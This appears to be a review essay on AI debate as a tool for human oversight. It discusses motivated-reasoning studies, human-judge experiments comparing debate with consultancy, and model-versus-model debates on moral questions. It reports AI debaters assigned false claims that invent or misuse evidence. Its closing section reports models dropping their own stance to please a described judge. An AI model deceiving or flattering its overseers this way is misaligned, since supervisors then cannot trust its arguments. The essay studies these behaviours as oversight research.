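The term $s_j$ covers whatever is the same for every model, including the strength of the available arguments and the audience's room to move. The term $t_{mj}$ is the model's own tilt. One model's results can't separate the two, which is the difficulty with the feminism experiment. But if two models argue about the same issue with similar people, subtracting one side difference from the other removes $s_j$:

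$$D_{1j} - D_{2j} = t_{1j} - t_{2j}$$

The control group's average also cancels, so this comparison doesn't need a control group, but it needs many participants. If opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of 15 points once researchers adjust for starting opinions, four groups of 1,000 people each give a margin of error of about 1.9 points. To detect smaller tilts, researchers would have to average over many issues. Those should include some where conservatives want the change and liberals oppose it, so that a preference for change isn't mistaken for a political leaning.

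Comparing models can't reveal a tilt they all share, and Aldahoul and colleagues' survey suggests that many lean the same way. To find a shared tilt, researchers could train a liberal-leaning and a conservative-leaning version of the same model and have both argue both sides. Aldahoul and colleagues tested only models arguing the side they leaned toward. If leaning matters, each version will argue its own side more persuasively than the other version does, even though both have the same arguments available.

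When a model refuses to argue a side, excluding those conversations would make it look more balanced than it is, but including them mixes unwillingness with weak argument. Researchers can report the difference in persuasion between sides with and without refusals, as Costello and colleagues did, and also report how often the model refused each side. A developer could then tell whether to change the instructions, choose another model, or keep that question out of debates between copies of the model.

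## Separating the effect of arguments from the effect of starting opinions

Judges who hear the same debate often disagree about who won. One possible reason is motivated reasoning, or judging arguments by whether their conclusion is welcome. If judges reason this way, their verdicts on a policy such as basic income mainly reflect what they already wanted. But judges who weigh every argument fairly can also disagree, just because they started with different opinions.

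### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence for motivated reasoning is over forty years old. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 students with firm views on the death penalty, half of them for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated the study's quality and reported how far their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the results:

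| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty after both | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. Both also reported moving further toward the side they already favored, which they called attitude polarization.

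The result cards alone moved both groups in the same direction. The card reporting deterrence raised support for the death penalty by 1.3 points among supporters and 0.4 among opponents, and the card reporting no deterrence lowered it by 0.7 points among supporters and 0.9 among opponents. The groups moved in opposite directions in response to a study only after they read the objections and replies. In an AI debate, the opposing debater supplies objections of this kind.

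Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found similar habits when people read arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger and argued against opposing ones. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to pick those from their own side. Taber and Lodge concluded that these habits make attitudes more extreme.

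### Evidence that opposed groups move together

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) disputes the claim about polarization. He argues that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive, by a similar small amount. For example, an argument for immigration slightly raises support among both supporters and opponents of immigration, so the gap between them stays about the same.

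Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty experiment with 118 people and got the original result. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points toward the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points away from it. Guess and Coppock object to the design because it had no control group and relied on participants to estimate how much their own views had changed. They note that no replication comparing ratings from before and after the experiment has found polarization.

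Those 118 people belonged to a larger experiment with nearly 700 participants. The researchers randomly gave each person two reports, which could find deterrence, find none or be inconclusive. They could then estimate how much each additional report changed people's answers on seven-point scales:

| | Belief in deterrence, per report finding it | Belief in deterrence, per report finding none | Support for the death penalty, per report finding deterrence | Support for the death penalty, per report finding none |
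|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Moderates | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.13 | −0.29 |
| Conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 | +0.01 | −0.26 |

Every estimate is in the direction of the evidence, though several are too small to distinguish from zero. Conservatives on average favoured the death penalty and liberals on average opposed it. Both groups changed their belief about deterrence more after unwelcome reports than after welcome ones, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning would produce.

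The reports changed beliefs about deterrence more than they changed support for the policy. Someone who opposes executions on principle can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them, so her unchanged opinion wouldn't mean she had ignored the evidence.

Polarization may still happen occasionally. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that a few people move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. They distinguish this from moving from a neutral position to a moderate one. Coppock also limits his claim to persuasive information, which he considers separate from group cues, such as learning which party supports a policy.

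### Two judges who both update correctly

The uneven ratings of the two studies, which look like bias, did replicate. But Guess and Coppock point out that people can rate evidence as poor and still become more confident in the conclusion it supports.

Suppose two judges are considering whether the death penalty deters murder. The believer is 80 percent confident that it does, and the doubter is 20 percent confident. Both assume that half of all studies are sound and always reach the correct result, while the other half are flawed and reach either result by chance. They then read a study that reports deterrence.

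If the death penalty deters murder, a study had a 75 percent chance of reporting this, because every sound study and half of the flawed ones would. If it doesn't, the chance was 25 percent. The result is therefore three times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the correct change in confidence:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is a judge's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and $p'$ is their confidence after. The likelihood ratio $L$, which is 3 in this example, is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

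| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 80% | 20% |
| Odds before | 4 | 0.25 |
| Odds after | 12 | 0.75 |
| Confidence after | 92% | 43% |
| Chance that the study is sound | 62% | 29% |

The last row also follows from the judges' assumptions. For the believer, the probability that the study was sound and reported deterrence was $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, and the probability that it was flawed and reported deterrence was $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Given the reported deterrence, the believer's probability that the study is sound is therefore $0.40/0.65$, or 62 percent. For the doubter, the same calculation gives $0.10/0.35$, or 29 percent.

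The doubter rates the study much lower than the believer does, yet both multiply their odds by three. Fair readers with different starting opinions would therefore give uneven ratings like those in the 1979 experiment, so the ratings alone can't show whether the students were biased.

If the judges now give verdicts, the believer says the claim is true and the doubter says it is false, even though both updated correctly. The doubter also moved further, by 23 percentage points compared with the believer's 12. Evidence against a strong opinion can change it more than evidence for it can, which may be why conservatives and liberals both responded more to unwelcome reports.

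### What a perfectly balanced debate returns

If the opposing debater then presents an equally good study that finds no deterrence, its likelihood ratio of 1/3 cancels the earlier 3. The believer goes back to 80 percent and the doubter to 20 percent, so each judge's verdict depends only on their starting opinion.

If 70 of 100 judges start out in favour of basic income and the debate is evenly matched, the side in favour wins 70 percent of the verdicts without persuading anyone. An experimenter who sees no judges change their minds can't tell whether the judges were closed-minded or the arguments were equally strong.

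When the arguments do favour one side, they change the verdicts only of judges who started fairly near the middle. Evidence with likelihood ratio $L$ in favour of a claim reverses the verdict of a judge whose starting confidence was between

$$\frac{1}{1+L} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{2}$$

With $L = 3$, this range runs from 25 to 50 percent. If few judges start within it, there will be few reversals, even if every judge listens fairly.

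Bayes' rule applies to claims that are true or false, and some people think moral claims are neither. The result for a balanced debate holds even without Bayes' rule, because a judge who weighs the considerations on each side will also keep her original verdict if the debate adds equal weight to both.

### Votes on a debating website

Votes on real debates follow starting opinions closely. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) describes a collection of 67,315 debates between users of debate.org, with 198,759 votes by readers. Voters recorded their position before and after each debate. They also compared the debaters on conduct, spelling, sources and how convincing their arguments were, and the website turned these choices into points. Many users listed their politics and religion on their profiles.

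For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, the researchers tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common winning side | 50.9% |
| Features of the text, such as politeness and rhetorical questions | 59.6% |
| Whether the voter and debater share an ideology | 80.4% |
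| Shared ideology and text together | 81.8% |

This comparison understates how much the arguments mattered. A prediction based only on the text is the same for every voter in a debate, so such predictions could match at most 75.4 percent of the votes. Politeness and rhetorical questions are poor measures of whether an argument is good. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so a conservative might have backed a fellow conservative without reading much.

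Awarding points also differs from changing one's mind. For debates on religion, Durmus and Cardie tried to predict which debater had convinced the voters who changed their position. Shared religious views and features of the text each predicted this correctly 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for always choosing the more common side. Starting beliefs therefore predicted who changed minds about religion no better than the text did, although they were much better than the text at predicting who got points in debates on politics. Part of this difference may come from the topic.

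Even the 80.4 percent figure is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because fair voters who heard evenly matched debates would also tend to side with the debater they already agreed with. On questions with known answers, starting beliefs can also affect how much a debate helps. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, debate's gain over consultancy was about 15 percent for mainstream judges and 5 percent for skeptics.

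### When the starting opinion comes from the AI

A judge with no opinion on a question may adopt the opinion of the model they are supervising. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes after learning that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered about 75 percent of them correctly.

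In the first study, 192 people answered four questions alone, discussed them with the model, and answered again. Half of them also read an argument for each answer before the discussion, much like a one-round debate. The idea goes back to Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), who proposed in *Considering the opposite* that people show less bias when prompted to consider possibilities at odds with their beliefs.

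Final accuracy was 73 percent for people who read both arguments and 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model itself, which scored 75 percent. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Reading both arguments also made people defer less to the model. On average, they multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 2.9, while people who had not read both multiplied them by about 5. For comparison, a person who knew only that the model was right 75 percent of the time should multiply the odds by 3. Deferring more did not hurt accuracy here, because the model was usually right, and the people who had not read both arguments gave slightly better probability estimates overall.

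In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check, which didn't improve their accuracy. After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened among participants promised $15 for every correct answer.

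Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They infer this from the rise in confidence, but a wrong answer can contain many true statements, and an unbiased reader who confirmed them online might also become more confident. A better test would compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Ten people did this and averaged 73 percent, about the same as the others, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, so the group is too small for a reliable comparison.

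Motivated reasoning is unlikely to explain this case, because hardly anyone wants a particular Lojban translation to be right. But a judge of a debate on basic income may prefer one answer and may also guess which one the model favours. Recchia and colleagues warn that such a guess could bias a judge before any debate begins.

### Warnings, opposition and agreement

People's view of the AI also affects how much its arguments persuade them. In the experiment where ChatGPT defended economists' consensus, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested two versions of their warning that the model favoured the opposing party. The short version mentioned only the model's training data. The longer one added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

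Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the short warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 percent. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent after the longer warning. Everyone started with at least moderate agreement, so part of the 1.20 points may be ordinary drift toward the middle of the scale. In that case, the warnings reduced persuasion by more than 23 and 28 percent.

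A notice that AI systems can be biased, without naming a party, had no detectable effect. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison consider the result closest to what motivated reasoning predicts. But a fair reader would also discount a slanted source. If an adviser would argue for a position whether or not it was true, his arguing for it is little evidence that it is true (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Most of the effect came from the short warning about the model's reliability, and adding material about Altman made little difference. This is at least as consistent with ordinary discounting as with party loyalty.

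People can distrust a chatbot and still change their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot always disagreed with the student, one always agreed, and one gave arguments for both sides.

| Chatbot | Changed position |
|---|---|
| Disagreed | 16 of 27 (59%) |
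| Agreed | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Gave both sides | 9 of 29 (31%) |

Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, but it changed the most positions. The difference was statistically significant when compared with the balanced chatbot, but narrowly missed the usual threshold when compared with the agreeing one. Nearly a third of the students changed position even when the chatbot agreed with them or gave both sides. Some of these changes may just be unstable answers, because the researchers counted a move to "not sure" as a change and had no control group of students who hadn't had a relevant conversation.

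Arguing back doesn't prevent persuasion. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on issues such as voting by mail. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and the rest wrote an essay alone.

People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved toward the other side 0.43 standard deviations more than people who defended it in an essay, and 0.20 more than people who argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. People in this experiment argued against unwelcome claims and were still persuaded, though Taber and Lodge treat such arguing as a sign of bias. Experimenters therefore can't measure resistance by counting a judge's objections.

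### Telling motivated reasoning from ordinary updating

Researchers can't tell from a verdict alone whether a judge was biased or was fair but started with a different opinion. They also need each judge's starting confidence and a measure of how much the evidence should count. Carro and colleagues recorded starting confidence for model judges too.

For a factual claim, such as whether the death penalty deters murder, experimenters can ask the judge how strongly a study's finding would count as evidence. They describe the study's method but not its result, then ask how likely the study would be to find deterrence if the death penalty deterred murder, and how likely if it didn't. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the judge's own likelihood ratio for that finding. A second pair of answers gives the ratio for the opposite finding. The judge has then committed to both ratios before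 knowing whether the result will be welcome.

The researchers next reveal one of the two results at random. Guess and Coppock did something similar with gun control, using two versions of a study that were nearly identical except that one linked strict laws to less gun crime and the other to more. The judge's responsiveness $k$ comes from

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k \ln L$$

If $k$ is 1, the judge updated exactly as much as her own answers implied. If it is 0, she ignored the evidence, and if it is negative, she moved the wrong way. Suppose a judge who is 80 percent confident reads an unwelcome study with $L = 1/3$. If she updated fully, she would drop to 57 percent. If she stops at 70 percent, $k$ is about 0.5.

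This could be general caution, in which case $k$ should also be about 0.5 for welcome results. Motivated reasoning predicts a lower $k$ for unwelcome results than for welcome ones.

Judges may not be able to give meaningful probabilities for a moral question. Researchers could instead remove the best argument from one side of a debate, choosing the side at random, and measure how much judges' confidence changes. Fair judges should respond about equally whichever side loses its argument, after adjusting for how far each judge's confidence could still move. Motivated judges should respond less when the missing argument was for the side they oppose, because they would have dismissed it anyway.

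Even if people clearly respond differently to welcome and unwelcome arguments, they might do so because they distrust the source. Coppock cautions that his persuasion experiments show whether information changes attitudes but not why, because researchers randomly assign the information but not the thinking that follows it. To test whether wanting a conclusion matters, they would also have to randomly assign who wants it.

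For example, judges could give their opinions on a rule for dividing real money between two groups of participants. The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to one of the groups and have everyone read the same debate about the rule. A gap between the two groups' verdicts would come from their stake in the outcome. Some of that gap could be self-interest, with no effect on how judges weigh arguments. To measure that part, the researchers could tell other judges their group, show them no debate, and compare their verdicts.

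## Running AI debates before human judges

Apart from the arguments and their own starting opinions, judges may be swayed by which debater is more capable, wrote more or spoke last. Researchers who run AI debates for human judges choose rules to prevent this. Two studies using questions with known answers have measured how much people's judgments improve under such rules.

### The rules of a debate

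Researchers usually have copies of one model argue opposing sides, so that neither side wins just because its debater is more capable overall. Rahman and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19. In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. A model may still argue one side better than the other, as happened in the persuasion experiments on opposing positions.

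Both studies assigned the sides, because debaters who choose freely might agree. Even then, a debater assigned a false claim may reinterpret it until it is nearly true, because developers train models to be truthful. Carro and colleagues therefore required each debater to argue from a fixed general position. The debater defending the false account of American policy on supersonic airliners had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This kept the two cases distinct, but it also committed one debater to a claim that a single counterexample could refute. In one debate, the opponent used its first turn to cite Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner that began carrying passengers in 1976. A debater free to defend the false claim more subtly might have misled more judges.

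Debaters need several rounds to answer each other. One debater wrote in its first turn that an American ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning market, although by its own dates Concorde entered service three years after the ban. An opponent can point this out only in a later round. Both studies used three rounds. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

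Word limits stop a debater from winning just by writing more. The technology study limited each turn to 100 words, mainly to keep the judges' attention, so a whole debate was about 600 words at most.

If debaters take turns, the second can always answer the first and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, so that neither had more to respond to. Neither debater can then answer a false claim the other makes in the final round. The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so the researchers prepared each of their 100 debates in both reading orders.

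For comparison, both studies used consultancy and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right 50 percent of the time.

Ideally, debate and consultancy would differ only in whether the expert has an opponent. In the COVID-19 study, judges could question the consultant or either debater in every round. In the technology study, consultancy judges asked questions, but debate judges read a finished transcript. If debate does better in that study, it does so even though its judges could not ask questions.

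### COVID-19 and climate claims

The 68 judges in the COVID-19 study, half of them skeptics, completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates, which took about 11 minutes each. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported false answers, and judges had to rely on what the models told them about these pages. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead afterwards |
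|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% to 55.9% | 64.2% to 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3% to 64.3% | 62.0% to 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% | 10.1 points |

In the latest version of the study, people also judged claims about climate change, and debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably closer to 4 on climate change.

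Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. Rahman and colleagues describe the improvement as largest for mainstream judges, at up to 15.2 points, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. Among skeptics, debate's lead was 4.7 points. Once the analysis allows for the same people judging several claims, that lead could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' leads. The study is therefore weak evidence that people's general beliefs affect how much a debate helps them.

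A more serious weakness in the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges were a selected group. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were thus more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher (63.2 percent against 61.4), but careful readers may benefit more from any procedure, so some of debate's 10-point lead may come from this selection.

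The lead also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84 percent of consultancies in which the consultant argued for it, and in about 37 percent of those in which the consultant argued against it. If the consultant is right a share $q$ of the time, and judges go on behaving in the same way, their accuracy will be

$$0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q)$$

Judges' accuracy with a consultant equals the 70 percent they reached with debate when $q$, the probability that the consultant is right, is about 0.7. A consultant that was right more often would have left these judges better informed than the debates did. Researchers set $q$ at one half as a worst case, but a model with a good record on similar questions would compare more favorably with debate.

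Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The Brier score measures this as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, judges' stated confidence was less informative than if they had all said 50 percent.

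### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after removing those from people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could apply what they learned in one debate to another. Each debate or consultancy covered one of ten subjects, such as nuclear fusion, lab-grown embryo models or images of black holes. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

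Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who judged a claim before and after reading a debate about it. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The rise after debate was statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

The debate and consultancy judges started 10 points apart, which makes the results harder to compare. Part of the gap arose because about half of the debate judges held the correct general belief about the technology, compared with 60 percent of the consultancy judges. The debate judges with a mistaken general belief also started unusually low, with 20 percent correct on the specific claim.

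Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but a simple calculation from the published figures gives an interval of about −6 to 24 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Measured as change from the judges' initial accuracy, debate's lead is about 19 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 36. But this comparison favours debate, because its judges started at 41 percent and the consultancy judges at 51. Judges who guess both times will on average move toward 50 percent without learning anything, which would raise the debate group's accuracy and barely change the consultancy group's.

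### Who changes their answer

Judges who guess again should switch answers equally often whether their first answer was right or wrong. Calculating the two switching rates separately therefore accounts for both guessing and differences in initial accuracy. In the table, "misled" is the share of initially correct judges who ended up wrong, and "corrected" is the share of initially wrong judges who ended up right. The percentages are calculated from the two studies' published figures.

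| Judges | Misled, debate | Misled, consultancy | Corrected, debate | Corrected, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 13% | 36% | 43% | 42% |
| COVID-19, skeptical | 17% | 25% | 46% | 49% |
| Technologies | 11% | 44% | 35% | 41% |

In the technology study, consultancy looks just like guessing, since judges abandoned 18 of 41 right answers and corrected 16 of 39 wrong ones. With debate, only 4 of 38 judges who started out right were misled, while 19 of 54 who started out wrong were corrected, a difference too large to put down to chance. This is better evidence for debate than the rise in average accuracy, and it holds even though the two groups started with different accuracy.

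The table also shows that debate's advantage over consultancy comes from misleading far fewer of the judges who were already right. Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, or slightly less often. A judge who starts with the right answer may hear a consultant argue only for the wrong one, whereas in a debate someone always defends her answer. A judge who starts with the wrong answer also has a debater on her side, but the correction rate fell only slightly. If debate had merely entrenched first opinions, that rate should have fallen as sharply as the rate of being misled.

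Judges' starting beliefs still affected their final answers. In the technology study, accuracy after a debate rose from 62 to 70 percent among people whose general belief was correct, and from 20 to 44 percent among people whose belief was mistaken. The second group gained more, partly because it had more room to improve, but it still chose the false claim more often than the true one.

### Related claims, groups and confident judges

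Carro and colleagues tested whether what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions, which would make debates more useful. They had 89 people judge one claim, read a debate about it, and then judge a different claim about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

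Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first claim and 58.4 percent on the second. The researchers conclude that the benefit of debate transfers, because 58.4 percent is almost the same as the 57.6 percent for people who judged the debated claim again. But the interval around 58.4 runs from 49 to 67 percent, which includes chance. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, which is too wide to show that they did equally well. Requiring debaters to argue from a general position also made transfer easier, because a judge who believed after the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could work out whether the second claim was true.

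Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. For the analysis only, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted the majority's answer as the group's. They used the answers each person gave after the debate and before any discussion. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it, and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more.

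Most of this gain comes from the debate, and simple arithmetic probably explains the rest. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The 216 judges' individual accuracy rose by 13 points. If it rose from 45 to 58 percent, the formula gives a rise from 43 to 62 percent for majorities, which almost exactly matches the observed result. Majority voting raises accuracy when most judges are right, as they were after the debates, and lowers it when most are wrong.

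Discussing the claim made judges more confident but not clearly more accurate. In one condition, people who had each read a debate discussed the claim in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another condition, one person discussed the claim with two models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

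People who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of those who had read a debate about the claim they judged, including some who went on to a discussion, 61.3 percent were right, compared with 75 percent of those who put their confidence at 85 or higher. Supervisors could discard verdicts below that threshold, but they would have kept only 28 percent. Whether this works also depends on the procedure, since consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, while accuracy fell slightly.

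### From answer keys to questions of value

One study used contested claims and the other used unfamiliar ones, but all the claims had correct answers. Without an answer key, the table of misled and corrected judges would show only how many changed their answers. In the technology study, 25 percent of judges did so after a debate and 43 percent after a consultancy. From those figures alone, an experimenter could reasonably conclude that debate makes people less willing to change their minds.

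Carro and colleagues left out value questions because, although such questions could show whether a debate shifts beliefs, a shift "would not necessarily indicate improved judgment quality." They plan to study these questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

There are still reasons to expect some of the benefit to carry over. Rahman and colleagues chose judges with firm views on a politically divisive subject, and debate improved both camps' accuracy equally. Many policy disagreements also rest partly on facts. For example, the judge who opposed basic income did so because she thought it would be added to every existing benefit, which is the kind of mistake that debates corrected in these studies.

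Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that it misled fewer people, and this may matter even more for questions of value. On the COVID-19 claims, a consultant that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have beaten debate, and developers can check how often a consultant is right on questions with known answers. Nobody can check this for questions about euthanasia, so a supervisor who has to rely on a model there has good reason to want an opponent arguing against it.

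In both studies, one debater was defending something false, so it had to invent, misuse or omit evidence, and its opponent could point this out. In that situation, a lie may be harder to defend than to refute. But two debaters on basic income can both be accurate throughout and still disagree, because one cares more about poverty and the other about rewarding work. Neither can win by exposing a lie, so the studies give no reason to expect the better answer to win, even if there is one.

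The judges also had less at stake than they seem to. Few people care whether a physics laboratory set a fusion record. COVID-19 is more divisive, but mainstream and skeptical judges began with almost the same accuracy on the specific claims, so a judge's general view rarely determined the answer. On a question such as abortion, a person's general view is often the answer itself. After a debate, people with a mistaken general belief about a technology were wrong more often than right, even though most of them had no reason to want that belief to be true.

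People may also differ in how well they judge, a possibility that the researchers who proposed debate raised at the start, according to Quanta Magazine. When questions have known answers, experimenters can find good judges by scoring them. Irving and Askell propose starting with such questions and moving on to value-laden ones. This would let experimenters choose judges by their scores, but it works only if judging facts and judging values are the same skill. The closest evidence so far is the transfer test, which moved only from one factual claim to another about the same technology and was too small to settle whether skill transfers even between those claims.

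Experimenters could learn more from debates on policies that involve some checkable facts. Before and after a debate on basic income, for example, judges would give a verdict and answer factual questions, such as what the proposal would cost and which benefits it would replace. Their answers would show which judges, if any, the debate had left better informed. If judges who had learned nothing changed their verdicts just as much as the others, the experimenters would have reason to distrust the verdicts. If only the better-informed judges changed theirs, the facts probably influenced them, though people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about the policy.

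## Running AI debates on moral and opinion questions

Debate is supposed to work because lying is harder than refuting a lie. In experiments with an answer key, researchers treat a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer. But a debater that believes the wrong answer isn't lying, and it may defend that answer as well as its opponent defends the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a definition from philosophy, in which lying means asserting what one believes to be false, whether or not it is false.

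With this definition, researchers can test debate's central assumption on questions that have no answer key, because they need to know only what each debater believes. If lying is hard, a model should win more often when it argues for the answer it normally gives (its own stance) than when it argues for the opposite.

### From stance to verdict

The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers recorded each debater's own stance on the 145 questions that had passed their consistency filter. For each question, they then described a judge who would probably disagree with that stance. For instance, when a model put duty above retribution, they described the judge as a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice.

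The researchers showed a model the question, the two possible answers and a description of the judge. They told it that its goal was to convince the judge, and asked which answer it wanted to defend. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not see the description and was instructed to be analytical and objective, even when a debater had chosen its side to please a judge described as vindictive.

Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. In alternating debates, one model chose a side and spoke first. Its opponent argued the other side and read each of the first model's speeches before replying. The models then repeated the debate with their roles swapped.

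In simultaneous debates, both models wrote each round's speech without seeing the other's. Each model argued both answers rather than choosing a side, and the judge read every transcript in both orders. Six pairs of models therefore produced 12 debates and 24 verdicts per question, or 3,480 verdicts in total. The researchers also ran 1,740 alternating debates and 1,160 consultancies.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

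If one answer is easier to defend, a model's win rate depends on how often it defends that answer. Carro and colleagues therefore average a model's win rates on the two sides. Suppose a model wins 90 percent of its debates on the easy side and 32 percent on the hard side against the same opponent. Its average is 61 percent, so it is more persuasive than its opponent.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. An Elo rating, a measure originally devised for chess, summarizes a player's results against everyone in one number. The difference between two ratings gives the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2:

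$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two ratings. The researchers use the 400-point scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They choose the ratings whose predicted probabilities best match the actual results.

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9. The predicted probability that o3 wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(12.9-110.7)/400}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-0.2445}} \approx 0.64$$

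The observed win rate was 61 percent. GPT-4o had a rating of −35.3 and Gemini had −88.3, and the same calculation works about as well for the other pairs:

| Pair | Predicted win rate of the first model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 61% |
| o3 and GPT-4o | 70% | 69% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | 57% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 63% |
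| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 56% |

The four ratings add up to zero, so a negative rating means only that a model did worse than the group's average. The ratings for o3 (107.6) and Claude (6.0) changed little in the alternating debates, but GPT-4o (−59.8) came slightly behind Gemini (−53.8) there. All these ratings reflect how often one judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sided with each model, so they don't show whether o3 was better at finding good answers or just better at persuading that judge.

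### Choosing a side to suit the judge

All four models often gave up their own stance when the described judge disagreed with it, but rarely did so when asked the same question without a description of a judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often before consultancies, where no opponent would contradict them, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often before debates.

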